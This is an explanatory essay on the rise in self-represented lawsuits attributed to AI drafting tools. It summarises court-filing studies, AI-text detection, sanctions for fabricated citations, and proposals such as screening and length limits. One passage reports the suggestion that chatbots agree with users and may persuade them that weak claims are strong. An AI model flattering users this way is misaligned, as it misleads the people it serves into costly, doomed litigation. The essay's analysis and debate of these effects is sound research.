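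Entries per case also rose by 23 per cent where both sides had lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, and warn of an arms race in which everyone writes more without resolving more disputes. The lawyers in these cases had no self-represented opponents to respond to, so any arms race here is between lawyers. If both lawyers double their output, the contest formula gives the same accuracy as before, but the judge has twice as much to read.

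Shah and Levy also looked for AI writing directly by running Pangram, a commercial detector, on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. Because the 2026 figure is based on only 200 complaints, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13 to 24 per cent. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, but too few by self-represented people to show how many of them use AI.

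Cases took about as long to finish as they did before the pandemic, and their outcomes changed little, though the outcome figures cover only cases that ended within 180 days. About 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter used to end that fast, and more than 4,000 did by spring 2025. Judges dismissed roughly 1,300 (65 per cent) of the extra 2,000, and roughly 500 (25 per cent) settled. If the kind of case people filed before AI still turns out as it used to, the additional cases were only slightly more likely than earlier ones to be dismissed, and slightly more likely to settle.

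In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar increase but worse results for complaints that look AI-written. Among about 2.8 million filings, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release and in an average of 16.94 per cent over the almost three years after it. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share had reached 22.3 per cent.

Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 self-represented complaints, mostly about civil rights, and flagged those with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that AI systems overuse. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the flagged ones looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 per cent of the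 others. Almost 48 per cent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 per cent of clear judgments and the others won 8.4 per cent, but the first figure is based on three wins out of 47, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they are newer on average. A new case that has already ended must have ended quickly, often by dismissal. Shah and Levy avoided this by following every case for the same 180 days, though they compared earlier and later cases rather than complaints with and without AI text.

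Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for the gap, if it is real. One is that AI systems write fluent legal prose more reliably than they assemble the specific facts that make a claim plausible, and federal judges care more about the facts. Because drafting is easier, people may also file cases they would once have dropped. Finally, chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may convince people that a weak case is strong.

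### Did AI cause the increase?

Neither study claims to prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of plaintiffs without it to compare against.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a substitute for that missing group. All three researchers disclose that they work for micro1, an AI company. They compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in 89 federal districts, which removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups, such as local court rules. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in the other cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after the researchers removed an earlier trend.

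The comparison is imperfect because about 90 per cent of prisoners' petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise. If something other than AI had discouraged everybody from hiring lawyers, the gap between the groups would still have changed.

The differences between types of case are more convincing evidence. Self-representation rose sharply in several kinds of suit that require a lot of drafting, including civil rights cases (from 26 to 38 per cent) and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes (from 11 to 21 per cent). It rose by only half a percentage point in intellectual property cases. In California's small claims courts, where lawyers can't appear and a claim is a one-page form, filings didn't rise at all. Easier drafting would produce roughly this pattern, although immigration cases also require a lot of drafting and showed no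 such rise. Zhang and colleagues caution that the timing alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other gradual changes.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked two other causes. One is economic hardship, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is that the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

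Debt lawsuits should mostly increase the number of self-represented *defendants*, and that number fell. Hardship could still have stopped some plaintiffs from hiring lawyers. The cuts in enforcement fit the evidence better, because they would produce more plaintiffs in the right kinds of case, and the largest jump came in 2025. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent in fiscal 2024, before the cuts began, so the cuts may have added to the increase but can't have started it.

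The response also objects that AI detectors can mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for AI text, and that the published test of Pangram didn't use legal documents. Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints partly answer the second objection, because they were legal documents and Pangram wrongly flagged only one. But self-represented people wrote too few of them for the result to be as reassuring about their filings. The response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings.

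AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase, given the timing, the kinds of cases and the growing amount of AI-generated text, but these studies don't show how much.

### What the extra filings do to opponents and judges

Lawyers and defendants who face AI-assisted opponents complain about the cost and effort. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that Kristin White, who defends employers, says a case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10 to 15 per cent more than a typical case. Another defence lawyer, Minh Vu, said her team was getting replies to its filings within an hour. Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* reports that a defendant in a Nevada civil rights case complained of an "inequity in effort", because a few clicks by the plaintiff had forced the court and the defendants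 to search the record for mistakes.

These accounts come from people with an interest in the matter. But even if White's estimate is typical, an extra 10 to 15 per cent is much less extreme than the example with 80 unanswered claims.

A few cases come closer. Strom describes a man who sued ICANN and Verisign, which help run the internet's address system, because he wanted names such as "a.com". He kept citing cases that didn't exist, even after apologising. The other side's lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for time spent on fake citations and other bad-faith litigation, and the judge awarded them more than $66,000. The man appealed with a 456-page opening brief and said he was training five other people to sue with AI.

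Judges also face floods of filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes the case of Donald Sauve, who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a complaint he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, plus 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz objected to plaintiffs who "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and leave the judge to look for a case in them.

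Sauve lost both times, and the man who wanted "a.com" lost in the trial court. These losses and the very low win rate in Shah and Levy's data suggest that federal judges rarely give in to sheer volume. But a judge who accepts a bad claim doesn't know it is bad, so a flood that worked would be much harder to find in the records than one that failed.

Undeserved settlements seem a more likely problem than undeserved judgments. A company might pay $20,000 to settle a worthless claim that would cost $50,000 to fight, without any judge making a mistake. Quick settlements of self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of that rise could be undeserved settlements, or, as Georgetown Law suggests, people without lawyers may be getting better results. To find out, someone would have to judge the merits of a sample of settled claims.

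Many of the extra claims may be good ones. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all of them filed by immigrants asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide applications it had delayed. They learned how from online guides. One applicant described drafting the papers with Microsoft's free AI assistant and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. Shah and Levy call these cases legitimate because each person had an application pending and a specific complaint about the delay. Some of these people might never have reached a judge without AI.

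More cases can hurt people with good claims, because the number of judges hardly changes. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases a year, 100 of them good, and recognises 90 of the good ones. AI then doubles the number of cases, so the court spends half as long on each and recognises only 80 per cent of the good ones. Ten people who would have won now lose. But if the 1,000 new cases include 50 good ones, 40 of those win, and the number of good claims that succeed rises from 90 to 120, even though the chance of success for each has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent.

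No study described here measures how often judges now miss good claims, but some judges say they are short of time. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, quotes Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal, who wrote in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber* that "Judges are a limited human resource". She warned that judges won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Short answers may be a sensible way to save time when the argument really is baseless, but they make it harder for a litigant or a higher court to notice when the judge has missed something.

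### Penalties and bans

One common response has been to punish fake citations. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that since 15 June, lawyers in Florida have had to certify that the cases they cite exist, and that judges there may penalise both lawyers and self-represented people for citing fake ones. In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel, a self-represented defendant, about his citations. When the problem continued, she ordered him to pay $2,900, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). Strom reports that by March 2026, American judges had fined at least 24 self-represented people over their use of AI, more than half of them since December.

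Lawyers have also relied on material that AI had invented. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal, the judges cited a database that listed 497 American cases of this.

It is reasonable to ask people to check citations, but this is harder for someone without a legal database or legal training. The Alberta Court of Appeal nevertheless said in *Reddy v Saroya*, as quoted by Hamilton on a Canadian law blog, that self-represented people, like lawyers, "should not expect leniency" if they ignore its rules on AI. The provincial court in neighbouring British Columbia offers gentler help in its *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court*, which explains that AI tools can invent cases and describes how to check their results.

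A person can cite a fake case and still have a good claim. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach who says he was wrongly removed from his jobs after complaining about discrimination against female athletes. A magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined him $500 for AI errors, and he is preparing for trial. The judge could have fined him much more, but that might have ended his claim before anyone had tested it.

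Some judges go further and refuse to read what a person files. Schiltz ordered staff to shred anything more from Sauve, and in *Avery v. Beauzil* (2026) a Florida appeals court barred a self-represented litigant from filing again, partly because of AI fabrications. Such orders completely stop a flood of filings, but they can also block a good claim the same person brings later.

New York legislators are considering a ban on AI tools that give legal advice. Such a ban would reduce hopeless filings, but it could also have kept the Vermont immigrants out of court. Cohen-Sasson argues against forbidding self-represented people to use AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt people with valid claims. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, has written that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who can't afford lawyers.

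### Screening and limits on length

Courts could get better at sorting filings instead of discouraging them. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges or special screening procedures, or letting judges use AI, which current guidance forbids for drafting opinions. They also mention a new lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. The trial in which AI assistance made reviewers of default judgments faster and more accurate gives some reason for hope, but those reviewers didn't face a large volume of hostile argument. Cohen-Sasson recommends training staff and carefully testing any AI tools that courts adopt.

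Screening can create new errors, because a clerk or an AI tool that learns to associate long, citation-filled complaints with bad claims may misclassify a good one. Even experienced judges can be unsure whether a person or an AI wrote a document. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida appeal judges criticised a lawyer's filings as "AI slop" and warned that courts "can drown in a flood of filings". The lawyer said she doesn't use AI to write them.

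Length limits avoid this problem because they apply no matter who wrote the document. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a federal judge whose court limits briefs to 15 pages unless the judge approves more. A self-represented plaintiff exceeded the limit, and the judge threw out the motion and the replies. The judge would normally have overlooked the length for someone without a lawyer, but this plaintiff had repeatedly filed briefs full of invented cases and quotations.

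A limit on volume can partly substitute for parity. A court can enforce it without knowing how much each side spends or which AI system it uses, and it keeps the opponent's task manageable, as the limit of 20 claims did in the first example. In experiments with similar limits, an AI persuader held to human length and speed lost its advantage over coached debaters, and an AI critic that had been winning almost every debate stopped doing so when held to 150 words.

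But the same limit hurts an unskilled advocate more than a skilled one. Suppose a tenant has 30 possible points to make against her landlord, of which three are good, and she can't tell which. If she picks at random, she has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one good point under a limit of 20, but only a 43 per cent chance under a limit of five. A lawyer who recognises the three good points can make all of them under either limit. A generous limit therefore prevents the largest volumes of argument without hurting her much, while a strict one makes the result depend on the legal skill she lacks. Letting her ask permission to exceed the limit, as the 15-page rule does, helps only if she knows enough to explain why she needs more space.

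Limits also apply to one document or case at a time, and a person who can produce a complaint in an afternoon can easily start another case. Sauve's 50 extra filings came with a new lawsuit after the court dismissed his first. Courts could limit how many suits one person brings, but the man who wanted "a.com" was already teaching other people to file their own suits.
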